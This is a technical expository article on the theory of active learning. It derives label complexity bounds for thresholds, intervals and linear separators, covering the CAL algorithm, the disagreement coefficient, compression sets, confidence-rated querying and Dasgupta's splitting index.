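# How many labels active learning can save: label complexity bounds and the limits of selective expert oversight

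## What does it mean to save labels?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples an expert labels. The usual alternative is passive learning, in which the expert labels every example in a random sample, as when a radiologist marks each scan in a batch as healthy or diseased. In both cases, the program looks for a rule that will label new examples correctly. An active learner starts with unlabeled examples and requests labels one at a time, so that each answer can guide the next request. The aim is to match the accuracy of passive learning with fewer labels.

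Saving labels matters because data often takes more effort to label than to collect. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of sorting web pages into news and other material. A crawler collects millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read each page to label it. For the image collection ImageNet, Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, reports that 48,940 annotators in 167 countries spent more than two years labelling roughly 15 million pictures. Active learning does not always reduce this work. According to Hanneke, methods that saved labels in many applications brought no benefit in about as many others, and some did worse than random choice. The main reason for wanting a theory is that trials alone cannot show whether such methods failed because they were poor or because no method could have succeeded.

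### The learning problem

The theory assumes that a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates each example independently. In the basic case, every label is 0 or 1. A rule assigns a label to every possible example, and its error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The learner searches a hypothesis class, a set of rules fixed in advance, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The best rule in the class has error ν, called the best-in-class error.

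If some rule in the class fits every label, ν is zero and the problem is realizable. In the agnostic setting, nothing is assumed about the labels, so the expert may be inconsistent or the true labelling rule may lie outside the class (misspecification). The learner can only try to come close to the best rule in the class, so its performance is measured by the excess error ε, which is the learned rule's error minus the best rule's error.

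No learner can guarantee a small excess error every time, because a random sample may be unrepresentative. *Introduction to the PAC Model* (Vaughan, 2011) explains the usual remedy, which is to allow a small probability δ of failure. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" refers to the allowed excess error ε.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines label complexity as the smallest n for which some learner, given at most n labels, has excess error no greater than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same learner must achieve this for every distribution in the family under study. To prove a lower bound, one must therefore show that every learner with fewer labels fails on at least one distribution in the family, which may differ from learner to learner.

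Active learners also differ in which labels they may request. In pool-based learning, the learner holds a collection of unlabelled examples sampled from the distribution and can request their labels in any order. In stream-based learning, examples arrive one by one, and the learner decides whether to request each label as the example arrives. Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, give the example of a spam filter that shows a message to the user only when it cannot classify the message itself. Hanneke and Yang's bounds apply equally to pools and streams. With membership queries, the learner can request the label of any point, including one it has made up. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that this freedom can matter a great deal for some classes, although a made-up example may be unlike anything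 an expert has seen.

### A threshold on a line

In the standard example, the learner has to find a single unknown number. In Vaughan's version, somebody counts everyone at or above a certain height as tall, and the learner has to find that cut-off. The hypothesis class contains one rule for each possible cut-off, and the labels contain no mistakes, so the problem is realizable.

Take ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. A passive learner draws m people at random, obtains a label for each, and picks any cut-off that fits. To see how large m must be, mark off a stretch of heights just below the true cut-off that holds a fraction ε of the population, and another such stretch just above it. If the sample includes someone from both stretches, every cut-off that fits the labels lies inside them and mislabels at most a fraction ε of people. A random person falls outside a given stretch with probability 1 −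 ε. All m people do so with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Either stretch could be the one left empty, so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = ln(2/δ)/ε,

which comes to 3,689 labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the same bound.

This figure holds even if the learner picks the worst cut-off that fits the labels. If heights were spread evenly, a learner that took the midpoint between the tallest "not tall" person and the shortest "tall" one would need only about 1,500 labels. The number would still grow with 1/ε, because only people very close to the cut-off help to locate it more exactly, and random sampling finds such a person about once in every 1/ε draws.

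Suppose an active learner starts with the same 3,689 people, but without their labels. When the people are sorted by height, the hidden labels are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, and the change can fall in any of 3,690 places. The learner requests the middle person's label, and either answer leaves 1,845 places. The second label leaves at most 923, the third at most 462, and after 12 only one place is left, so the learner can infer the other 3,677 labels. Its labelled sample is then identical to the passive learner's, so the same guarantee holds, whatever the distribution of heights.

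The rules that remain consistent with the labels seen so far make up the version space. Here each request cuts it roughly in half, measured by the number of places where the change could still fall. The advantage grows as the target becomes stricter, as the figures for δ = 0.05 show:

| Target error ε | Random labels that suffice | Labels for binary search over a pool of that size |
|---|---|---|
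| 0.01 | 369 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 3,689 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 36,889 | 16 |
| 0.000001 | 3,688,880 | 22 |

Learning theorists call this kind of saving exponential because the number of labels grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Equivalently, the passive learner's error falls in proportion to 1/n after n labels, while the active learner's falls by a constant factor with each new label. Saving a fixed fraction of the labels is a much weaker gain. A learner that always needed a third of the passive labels might still be useful, but it would need ten times as many labels for every extra decimal place of accuracy. Zhu notes that exponential gains typically appear only for fairly simple hypothesis classes and under favourable kinds of label noise.

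### The passive benchmark

The standard way to measure the richness of a class is its VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The number of rules in a class is a poor measure of richness because there are infinitely many thresholds, yet they are easy to learn.

A threshold can give a single point either label. With two points, no threshold can label the lower one 1 and the higher one 0, so thresholds have d = 1. Intervals, which label everything inside them 1, have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4, because a rectangle that encloses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of any five points also encloses the fifth. In these examples d equals the number of parameters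 that define a rule, but this is not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension d matters because if a class can label a set of points in every possible way, the labels of some points don't help predict the labels of the rest. If d is infinite, no fixed number of labels of randomly drawn points is enough for all distributions.

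If d is finite and the problem is realizable, passive learning needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, or d/ε for short. The textbook upper bound, for a learner that returns any rule fitting its sample, multiplies d by log(1/ε). In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) credit Hanneke with the first proof that a better learner avoids this factor with high probability.

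Agnostic learning is more expensive, since the learner has to compare rules that all make mistakes. Suppose two rules each err on about a fraction ν of examples, and one is better by ε. Error rates estimated from n labels fluctuate by roughly √(ν/n). The fluctuation has to shrink below ε before the difference shows, and that takes about ν/ε² labels. Mathiasen and colleagues settled the exact order in August 2026. They constructed a learner whose excess error after n labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

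√(ν(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

and this matches a known lower bound up to the constant. Solved for n, it gives a label complexity of order

ν(d + log(1/δ))/ε² + (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

When ε is well below ν, the ν/ε² term dominates, and the benchmark is dν/ε² to leading order. For d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and δ, dν/ε² is 10,000 and d/ε is 1,000. At ε = 0.001, they are 1,000,000 and 10,000. These figures show how the requirement grows, but they can't be used to set a labelling budget because the constant in the 2026 theorem is 200 million. That constant is an artefact of the proof technique, and nobody expects to see it in practice.

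### The one-bit limit

A learner also needs some minimum number of questions, however well it chooses them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k cases. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) used this limit to derive a lower bound on the number of questions needed by a learner that may ask any yes-or-no question about the unknown rule.

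Suppose the class contains N rules, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of examples. No single output can be within ε of two of them, so the learner needs a different output for each. The answers to k yes-or-no questions can form at most 2^k sequences, so a learner that must always succeed needs at least log₂ N questions. If the learner may fail with probability δ, the bound becomes log₂((1 − δ)N), so even allowing it to fail half the time lowers the bound by only one question.

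For thresholds on evenly spread data and ε = 0.001, there is room for 500 cut-offs slightly more than 0.002 apart. The learner therefore needs at least nine questions, whether or not it is allowed to fail with probability δ = 0.05. Nine are enough if the learner knows the distribution, because nine halvings narrow the range to 1/512, and the midpoint of that range is within 0.001 of the truth. The 12 requests in the pool example find exactly where the labels change in the sample, which is slightly more than the target requires.

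The floor is still low in richer classes. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways once m exceeds d + 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The number of ideal yes-or-no questions needed to determine every label therefore grows like d log(m/d). With d = 10 and a pool of 100,000 examples, 148 such questions would be enough.

An expert who labels examples, though, can only tell the learner what label a given example has. In the threshold problem there is always an example whose label splits the remaining candidates evenly. Other classes may offer no such example, and the label complexity can then be far higher than the counting lower bound. Hanneke and Yang prove that a learner limited to label requests needs at least on the order of max{d, log(1/ε)} labels for every infinite class in the realizable case.

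### What counts as free

Label complexity counts only labels. Hanneke and Yang assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples, and they expect the methods behind their upper bounds to use a great many. The binary search above still required the heights of 3,689 people. If each example is a patient whom someone has to recruit and examine, a method that saves only on the final diagnosis may save very little. Computing time is also left out, although keeping track of which rules remain after each answer can take a great deal of computation. An easy label also counts the same as one that an expert deliberates over for an hour.

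Unlabelled examples also show the learner where the data lie. Kulkarni and colleagues considered a learner that receives no sample but may ask any yes-or-no question, even about the distribution. If it must succeed under every distribution with a fixed number of questions, it can learn only finite classes. It cannot learn even thresholds, which are easy for a passive learner, because no fixed number of answers is enough to find where on the line the probability is concentrated.

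Finally, a bound's usefulness depends on which distributions it covers. A distribution-free bound, like the one in the threshold calculation, holds whatever distribution the examples come from. Other bounds hold only for one distribution or a restricted family, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. The difference is large in active learning because, for some classes, selecting which examples to label saves essentially nothing in the worst case but allows real savings once the distribution is restricted. A distribution-free lower bound therefore rules out a general guarantee of savings, though particular datasets may still permit large ones. To rely on an upper bound for a restricted family, users need some reason to think their data belong to it.

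## How does querying only disputed examples save labels?

Binary search relies on a natural order among the examples, which few hypothesis classes provide. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed a method that works with any class. The learner asks the expert about an example only if the labels it already has don't determine the answer. Researchers call the method CAL, after its inventors' initials. An earlier conference paper, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, described the same principle as searching only a "region of uncertainty", where misclassification is still possible.

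### The CAL algorithm

CAL applies to the realizable case. The learner begins with the whole class as its version space and works through unlabelled examples in random order:

1. Take the next example and look for two surviving rules, one that labels it 0 and one that labels it 1.
2. If both exist, request the label and discard every rule that gets it wrong.
3. If all surviving rules agree, infer the label without asking, and move on.
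4. When the label budget runs out, or no example is in dispute any longer, return any surviving rule.

The inferred labels are always correct because the true rule never leaves the version space. They add no information because every rule left in the version space already agrees with them. After m examples, the learner therefore has the same version space as a passive learner given all m labels, so the passive guarantee still applies. On a given sample, CAL never requests more labels than passive learning would use.

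Suppose the learner processes the 3,689 people from the height example one at a time, in random order. It requests a person's label only if that person is closer to the cut-off than everyone seen so far on the same side. At most two of the first t people are the nearest on their side, and the t-th person is equally likely to be any of the t, so the probability of a request is at most 2/t. Adding up these probabilities gives at most about 17 requests on average, compared with 12 for binary search.

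CAL comes this close just by skipping labels that it can work out. It doesn't otherwise select informative examples, so Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, describes it as "the very least we could expect" of an active learner. Every example it processes ends up with a correct label, so it also makes good use of unlabelled data.

### The disagreement coefficient

The faster the disputed region shrinks, the more labels CAL saves. Rules with small error are each wrong on only a few examples, but they may be wrong on different ones, so the disputed region can still be large. Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient θ to measure this effect in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (2007).

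The definition has two ingredients. The region of disagreement of a set V of rules, written DIS(V), contains every example to which two rules in V give different labels. The ball B(h*, r) contains every rule that differs from the best rule h* on at most a fraction r of examples. In the realizable case, these are simply the rules with error at most r. The coefficient is

θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(h*, r)))/r,

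where P is the probability that a random example falls in the region, and "sup" (supremum) means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. If θ is 10, for instance, the rules with error up to 1% can dispute at most 10% of examples between them. Wang (2011), in *Smoothness, Disagreement Coefficient, and the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, notes that θ(ε) lies between 1 and 1/ε in any non-trivial problem.

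### Why CAL needs about θd log(1/ε) labels

In their lecture notes *Active Learning*, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) give a short proof for a variant of CAL that requests labels in batches. Suppose the disputed region currently has probability p. The true rule is one of the surviving rules, so any surviving rule makes all its mistakes inside this region. If its overall error is above p/(2θ), it must therefore be wrong on more than a fraction 1/(2θ) of the disputed examples.

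The learner now requests the labels of k random examples from the disputed region. A rule that is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of them survives with probability at most (1 − 1/(2θ))^k, which is at most e^(−k/(2θ)). If the class contains N rules and the learner plans n rounds, then

k = 2θ ln(nN/δ)

labels are enough to remove all such rules, except with probability δ/n. The remaining rules all have error at most p/(2θ). By the definition of θ, they dispute a region of probability at most θ · p/(2θ) = p/2. One batch has thus halved the disputed region, and log₂(1/ε) batches bring it below ε. No surviving rule can then have error above ε.

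For a class of 1,000 thresholds, with θ = 2, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the calculation gives ten batches of 49 labels, or 490 in total. The standard bound for passive learning with a finite class, ln(N/δ)/ε, gives 9,904 labels.

An infinite class of VC dimension d calls for a different count within each batch. The learner has to solve an ordinary passive problem inside the disputed region, but only to accuracy 1/(2θ), which does not depend on ε. At a cost of d divided by the accuracy, this takes about 2θd labels. Each halving of the error therefore costs on the order of θd labels, and the total is about θd log(1/ε). Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, state the bound in full as a constant times

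θ(ε) · (d ln(eθ(ε)) + ln(log₂(1/ε)/δ)) · log₂(1/ε).

The extra ln θ arises because CAL may return any surviving rule, so even the worst survivor has to be accurate.

The same result follows from taking the stream one example at a time. After t examples, the surviving rules have error of about d/t, so they disagree on at most about θd/t of the distribution, and the next example needs a label with at most that probability. Summing over the first m examples gives an expected total of at most about θd ln m labels, whereas a passive learner would label all m examples.

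The saving is exponential if θ is a constant, but the bound is no better than the passive one if θ is close to 1/ε. Wiener and colleagues also prove a converse. For a fixed class of finite VC dimension and a fixed distribution on which passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, CAL's label complexity grows like a power of log(1/ε) if and only if θ(ε) does. A large θ is therefore a real obstacle for CAL, though another method may avoid it.

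### Values of the coefficient

For thresholds, θ is 2 when the examples are evenly spread. A rule with error at most r has its cut-off within r of the true one on either side, so the disputed region has probability 2r. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz show that θ is at most 2 under any other distribution.

For intervals, θ depends on the width of the true interval. Suppose the examples are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the true rule labels an interval of width w as 1. If r is smaller than w, any rule within distance r has both ends within r of the true ends. Each end can move in two directions, so the disputed region has probability at most 4r. If r is larger than w, a tiny interval anywhere on the line is also within distance r of the truth, because it mislabels only the true interval (a fraction w of examples) and the sliver it covers. Every example is then in dispute, and the ratio is 1/r,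 which approaches 1/w as r decreases to w. Hanneke combines the two cases as θ = max{1/w, 4}. An interval that covers half of the line has θ = 4, and one that covers a thousandth of it has θ = 1,000.

If the true interval is empty, then for every r > 0, small enough intervals anywhere on the line are within distance r of it, so θ(ε) = 1/ε. CAL then queries every label, and each answer is 0, which excludes only the intervals containing that point. Hanneke uses rectangles in the plane to make the same point in a 2014 survey. As long as every answer is negative, the disputed region is the whole plane except the points already labelled.

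The standard example in many dimensions is a linear separator through the centre of a sphere, with examples spread evenly over the surface. Each rule cuts the sphere into two halves, and d is both the number of dimensions and the VC dimension. Two rules whose boundaries differ by an angle a disagree on a fraction a/π of the surface, so the rules within distance r of the truth are those tilted by at most πr. Since they may tilt in any direction, they disagree over a band that extends about πr to either side of the true boundary (taking the sphere's radius as 1). In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies within about 1/√d of any equator. For small r, the band therefore holds about √(2πd) · r of the surface, which makes θ about √(2πd), or 25 when d = 100. Hanneke gives exact limits for θ, between (π/4)√d and π√d. Because θ grows as √d, CAL's bound grows as d^(3/2) log(1/ε).

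| Problem | θ | CAL's bound, to leading order |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, any distribution | at most 2 | log(1/ε) |
| Interval of width w, evenly spread examples | max{1/w, 4} | θ log(1/ε) |
| Empty interval, evenly spread examples | 1/ε | no saving |
| Separator through the centre, evenly covered sphere | order √d | d^(3/2) log(1/ε) |

These values don't depend on the examples being spread perfectly evenly. Hanneke shows that if a second distribution gives every region between λ and 1/λ times its original probability, θ changes by at most a factor of 1/λ², which is four when λ = 1/2. When data come from a mixture of two sources, θ is at most the sum of its values for the two sources.

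### Smooth classes

For classes described by a finite number of parameters, θ is often bounded by a constant however small ε becomes. Wang credits Friedman with general smoothness conditions under which this holds. Roughly, if the boundary moves smoothly as the parameters change, a rule that differs from the truth on a small fraction r of examples has a boundary within a distance of order r of the true one everywhere, so all such rules together disagree only on a thin strip. Wiener and colleagues report a bound of this kind for linear separators when the examples have a bounded density on a bounded region and the true boundary crosses that region at a point where the density is continuous.

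The constant depends on the unknown true rule and may still be large, as it is for narrow intervals. The result can also be weaker when the data are unbounded. For linear separators in k dimensions and a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with uncorrelated coordinates, Wiener and colleagues bound θ by a constant times (log(1/ε))^(k−1). The saving is still exponential in the usual sense, but because the exponent grows with the dimension, the bound is a poor guarantee for data with hundreds of features.

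Wang studied richer classes, in which the boundary is the graph of a smooth function of k variables and no finite list of parameters describes it. Their VC dimension is infinite, so the bound above does not apply directly, but θ still enters into the bounds that do. If the boundary function has q bounded derivatives, with q greater than k, and the density of the examples does not vary too abruptly, θ(ε) is at most of order

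(1/ε)^(k/(q+k)).

A curve in the plane with two bounded derivatives has k = 1 and q = 2, so θ grows no faster than the cube root of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, this is 10 at ε = 0.001, compared with a maximum of 1,000. For infinitely smooth boundaries, Wang's bound falls to a power of log(1/ε), under the stronger condition that the density lies between two positive constants. Smoothness helps because a smooth boundary that strays far from the true one at any point can't return to it immediately, so the two enclose a substantial area between them. A rule with a small error therefore can't stray far from the true boundary at any point.

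### Version space compression

The product θd can overstate how many labels CAL requests. Wiener and colleagues use a more direct measure, the version space compression set size, which is the smallest number of labelled examples from a sample that would leave the same version space as the whole sample. For thresholds it is at most two, since the nearest person on each side of the cut-off makes all the other labels redundant.

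CAL must request at least this many labels, because the labels it requests determine the version space on their own. It does not request many more, because it requests the label of the last of t examples only if the other t − 1 labels do not imply it, and such an example must be in every compression set. If the compression set never has more than c examples, the last example belongs to it with probability at most c/t, because the examples arrive in random order. The same argument gave 2/t for thresholds. Summing these probabilities shows that CAL requests at most about c ln m of the first m labels on average. Wiener and colleagues prove a version of this bound that holds with high probability but has additional logarithmic factors.

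The measures give very different values for an interval of width 0.01. CAL requests every label until the first positive example appears, which takes about 100 draws. After that, four examples determine the version space, namely the two outermost positives and the nearest negative on each side. For a sample of 100,000, which is large enough for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the expected total is at most about 143 requests. The product θd log₂(1/ε) is about 2,700 because it includes the labels needed to find the interval again each time the error halves.

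The gap can also grow with the complexity of the class. Wiener and colleagues consider unions of k equally spaced intervals, for which d = 2k and θ is about 4k, so θd is of order k². Once the sample contains points from every interval and every gap, at most 4k examples determine the version space, and the number of labels CAL actually requests grows only in proportion to k, ignoring logarithmic factors. In general, the two measures differ by at most a factor of about d, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

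The sharper measure can also be used to show that CAL is close to the best possible method on some problems. Wiener and colleagues show that CAL needs about k/λ labels, times logarithmic factors, to learn k-dimensional rectangles that contain at least a fraction λ of the examples, if the examples' coordinates are independent. They also prove that when the examples are evenly spread, any active learner needs at least about k log(1/(kε)) or 1/λ labels, whichever is larger. If λ is not small, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

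### Asking only where enough is at stake

CAL wastes labels on the sphere because it requests the label of any disputed example, even if only a tiny minority of the surviving rules disagree with the rest. An example at the outer edge of the disputed band is disputed only by rules tilted almost as far as possible in one direction. Its label will almost certainly match what nearly all the rules predict, so it will remove very few of them.

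CAL requests labels in a band about √d times wider than it needs to be. A rule tilted by a small angle a can mislabel an example only if the example's distance from the true boundary is less than about a times its coordinate in the direction of the tilt. On a sphere in d dimensions, that coordinate is typically about 1/√d, so most of any one rule's mistakes lie within about a/√d of the boundary. The band that all the rules dispute together, however, extends to a distance of a.

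Margin-based methods, which Balcan, Broder and Zhang introduced in 2007, keep one current separator and request labels only in a narrow band around its boundary. They use those labels to improve the separator, then narrow the band for the next round. Some surviving rules may disagree outside the band, but on too few examples to matter at that stage. However, the right width comes from the geometry of particular distributions, and it's not obvious what should replace it for a different class of rules.

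Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, proposed a general replacement for querying all disputed examples. It uses confidence-rated prediction, in which a predictor may abstain instead of giving a label. In each round, the learner has a set of surviving rules and a target error r. It builds a predictor that abstains as rarely as possible while the labels it gives differ from each surviving rule's on at most a small fraction η of all examples. The learner then requests labels only for examples on which the predictor abstains.

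Finding the best such predictor means solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Each unlabelled example has three unknowns, the probabilities of predicting 1, predicting 0 and abstaining, which add up to one. The programme minimises total abstention, with one constraint for each surviving rule to limit its expected disagreement with the predictor. If η is zero, the predictor must abstain on exactly the disputed examples, and the method reduces to disagreement-based querying. Zhang and Chaudhuri instead set η to a small fixed fraction of the round's target error, so the predictor need not abstain on examples that only a few unusual rules dispute.

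This relaxation is safe because the learner only needs to be accurate overall. Let φ be the probability of abstention. Since the predictor already limits disagreement elsewhere, an error rate of order r/φ on the abstained examples adds only order r to the total error. Reaching that rate takes about dφ/r labels, so φ/r replaces the θ in CAL's label bound. The ratio φ/r is never larger than θ, because allowing some disagreement can only reduce abstention.

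For linear separators through the centre, Zhang and Chaudhuri bound φ/r by a constant under any log-concave distribution with standardised coordinates. This family includes the Gaussian, and their result covers the evenly covered sphere as well. The number of labels falls to about

d log(1/ε),

leaving out δ and a log log term. Their comparison bound for disagreement-based learning is larger by a factor of order √d log(1/ε), and part of that factor may reflect looser analysis. The √d comes from the width of the band, and with d = 100 it is a tenfold saving. The new bound matches the margin-based methods, and little room for improvement remains. About (1/ε)^(d−1) separators fit on the sphere at distances of order ε from one another, leaving out constants, so by the one-bit limit even ideal yes-or-no questions would have to number about d log(1/ε).

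Zhang and Chaudhuri's more selective method requests fewer labels than CAL but needs more unlabelled examples and more computation. CAL uses about as many unlabelled examples as a passive learner, on the order of d/ε, while Zhang and Chaudhuri's proof uses a fresh sample of order d/ε² in the last round. With their constants, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that sample contains more than 60 trillion examples even for d = 1. The number is this large because the proof is cautious, but the dependence on 1/ε² would matter wherever examples are scarce. The linear programme may also have very many constraints. CAL's caution also makes it easy to adapt to noisy labels, since the learner can discard a rule only when there is strong statistical evidence that another rule is better.

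Querying more selectively does not help when the true rule is the empty interval. Suppose every interval of width r could still be the true one. When r is small, a predictor that may differ from each of them on at most r/256 of the examples must abstain more than 99% of the time, so the learner requests nearly every label, as CAL does. The largest value θ can take over all distributions and true rules is the class's star number s or 1/ε, whichever is smaller.

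## When does selection save nothing even with perfect labels?

When the true rule is the empty interval, both CAL and the more selective method of Zhang and Chaudhuri request nearly every label. A better method can't fix this, because any learner that must succeed for every interval needs about 1/ε labels, even if it is given the distribution of the examples and has unlimited computing time.

### A single positive stretch

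Suppose the line is divided into 1/ε stretches, each holding a fraction ε of the examples, and the learner knows that the positive examples, if there are any, fill exactly one stretch. For ε = 0.001 there are 1,000 stretches, and ten ideal yes-or-no questions of the form "is the positive stretch among these?" would be enough to find the positive stretch or show that there is none. But a label reveals only whether one particular stretch is positive. If it is negative, 999 stretches remain, and the expert may keep answering no, so the learner has to check the stretches one by one. When all 1,000 stretches are equally likely to be the positive one, the first label provides only about 0.011 bits of information.

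A full proof also has to cover learners that choose at random and sometimes fail. Hanneke and Yang give one, building on an obstruction that Dasgupta described in *Coarse Sample Complexity Bounds for Active Learning* (2005). Let t points each have probability 1/t, where t is the largest integer for which 1/t exceeds ε. For ε = 0.001, t is 999. A single mistake on these points then pushes the error above ε. Let h₀ be the rule that labels every point 0, and let hᵢ be the rule that labels the i-th point 1 and all others 0.

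If h₀ is true, every answer is 0, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must return the label 0 for all t points. Now suppose that hᵢ is true instead. Unless the learner requests the label of the i-th point, it sees the same answers as before and returns the same output, which is now wrong. With n labels it can check at most n of the t points. Averaged over all the hᵢ, its probability of failure is therefore at least

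(1 − δ)(1 − n/t),

and for at least one hᵢ it is no smaller than this average. With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 947 labels to keep the failure probability below δ, compared with 12 for a threshold at the same accuracy. More unlabelled examples would not help, since the learner in this proof already knows where all the points are.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman show that, despite lower bounds of this kind, large savings are often possible in the limit if the learner doesn't have to verify that it has succeeded.

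### Points on a circle

The same problem arises for halfspaces, the rules that label everything on one side of a straight line positive and everything on the other side negative. Dasgupta places the examples around a circle. A line that passes near the edge cuts off a short arc, so the learner can face 1/ε separate arcs, each with a fraction ε of the examples, any one of which might be the only negative one. Checking one arc tells the learner nothing about the others, so it again needs about 1/ε labels.

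This is consistent with the exponential savings for separators on a sphere, because those separators had to pass through the centre, which made both labels common. If the line can be offset from the centre, the guarantee disappears, even in two dimensions with evenly spread examples. Wang and Dughmi describe the same construction for points on any convex curve, since a line can separate each point from all the rest. They also show that halfspaces in the plane become easy again if the learner can make up its own examples, while intervals stay hard.

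The number of labels a learner needs depends on the true line. Let p be the fraction of examples on its smaller side. Dasgupta's learner requests labels for random examples until it has seen both a positive and a negative, which takes about 1/p requests if p is small. It then uses two binary searches to find where the line crosses the circle. For ε = 0.001, the binary searches take about 20 labels whatever the value of p. Finding both labels takes about three requests if p is one half, 10 if p is 0.1 and 100 if p is 0.01. It takes the most requests, about 1,000, when p is just above ε. If p is below ε, the learner can ignore the smaller side, because a rule that gives every example the same label is already accurate enough.

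### The splitting index

Dasgupta's splitting index measures how much progress a learner can make with a query, for a given distribution and neighbourhood of rules. The distance between two rules is the probability that they disagree on a random example. If no two surviving rules are more than ε apart, the learner can safely return any of them. If two survivors are more than ε apart, any rule it returns is more than ε/2 away from at least one of them, and that one may be the truth. The learner must therefore eliminate at least one rule from every pair that is more than ε apart.

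Take any finite collection Q of such pairs. The label of an example x breaks up all pairs whose two rules disagree on x, as well as those whose rules agree on the wrong label. Since the learner can't know the answer in advance, only the less helpful answer counts. Dasgupta says that x ρ-splits Q if

max{|Q₁(x)|, |Q₀(x)|} ≤ (1 − ρ)|Q|,

where Q₁(x) contains the pairs whose rules both label x 1, and Q₀(x) those whose rules both label it 0. Suppose Q has ten pairs, of which two agree on 1, three agree on 0 and five disagree. The answer 1 leaves two pairs and the answer 0 leaves three, so the query is certain to break up at least seven, and ρ is 0.7.

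A set S of rules is (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable if, for every finite collection of pairs from S that are more than ε apart, a random example ρ-splits the collection with probability at least τ. A large ρ means labeling such an example eliminates a large fraction of the pairs, whichever label it receives. A small τ means these examples may be rare, so the learner may need a large pool to find one.

If S is not (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable for some τ below one half, a learner needs at least 1/τ unlabelled examples or at least 1/ρ labels to reach error ε for every rule in S with probability above 3/4. By definition, some collection Q of pairs is ρ-split by a random example with probability below τ. A pool of fewer than 1/τ examples therefore has at least a one in four chance of containing no example that ρ-splits Q. In that case, every query has an answer that breaks up less than a fraction ρ of the pairs,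 so if the learner keeps receiving such answers, some pairs remain until it has used about 1/ρ labels. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) contains a version of this argument for any fixed distribution, which covers pools of any size by letting τ shrink to zero.

**Upper bound.** Dasgupta's algorithm first replaces the class with a finite set of rules that comes close to every rule in the class. It then breaks up all pairs more than 1/2 apart, then all pairs more than 1/4 apart, and so on down to about ε. Each time, it draws a batch of unlabelled examples and requests the label of the one that splits the remaining pairs best. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the finite set has about (1/ε)^d rules, which form about (1/ε)^(2d) pairs. Each query leaves at most a fraction 1 − ρ of them, so about (2d/ρ) ln(1/ε) queries are enough at one distance. There are about log₂(1/ε) distances to go through,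 and the total is of order

(d/ρ) log²(1/ε),

which is the form that *Diameter-Based Active Learning* (2017) gives, up to further logarithmic factors. The number of unlabelled examples is of order d/(ρτ), again leaving out logarithms. Dasgupta calls the algorithm "hopelessly intractable" and uses it only to prove the bound.

The two bounds differ by a factor of d and some logarithms, so the splitting index is nearly tight for a given class and distribution, according to *Activized Learning* (2011). The index also can't fall much below ε, because a random example separates two rules with probability equal to their distance. On average, it therefore separates more than a fraction ε of the pairs in any collection whose pairs are more than ε apart. This makes the upper bound about d/ε in the worst case, the same as for passive learning.

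### Thresholds and intervals compared

For thresholds, ρ is 1/2. Each pair consists of a lower and a higher cut-off with more than a fraction ε of the examples between them. The learner sorts the pairs by their lower cut-offs and requests the label of an example from the stretch of probability ε just above the median lower cut-off. If the label is 0, the true cut-off lies higher, which eliminates the lower cut-off in the first half of the pairs. If it is 1, the true cut-off lies at or below the example, which eliminates the higher cut-off in the second half, because each of those lies beyond the stretch. Either label therefore eliminates a cut-off from half of the pairs. A random example falls in the stretch with probability ε, so τ is at least ε.

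For the empty interval, we can again use the 1/ε stretches, pairing the empty rule with each interval that fills one of them. An example from one stretch separates only one pair, because both rules in every other pair label it 0. If its label is 0, only that pair is eliminated, so ρ is at most ε.

By contrast, when the target interval contains a fraction r of the examples, with r greater than 4ε, each query makes real progress however small ε is, once the learner has roughly located the interval. If all surviving rules are within distance 4ε of the truth, their ends must lie close to the true ends, in zones with a total probability of at most 16ε. Two survivors more than ε apart disagree on more than a fraction ε of all examples, so a random example from the zones separates them with probability at least 1/16. On average, the example separates at least 1/16 of any collection of such pairs,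 so it separates at least 1/32 of them with probability at least 1/32, and ρ is therefore a constant.

| True rule | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/2 | ε |
| Interval with more than 4ε of the examples, roughly located | 1/32 | ε/8 |
| Empty interval | at most ε | any |
| Separator through the centre, evenly covered sphere, small ε | 1/8 | order ε/√d |

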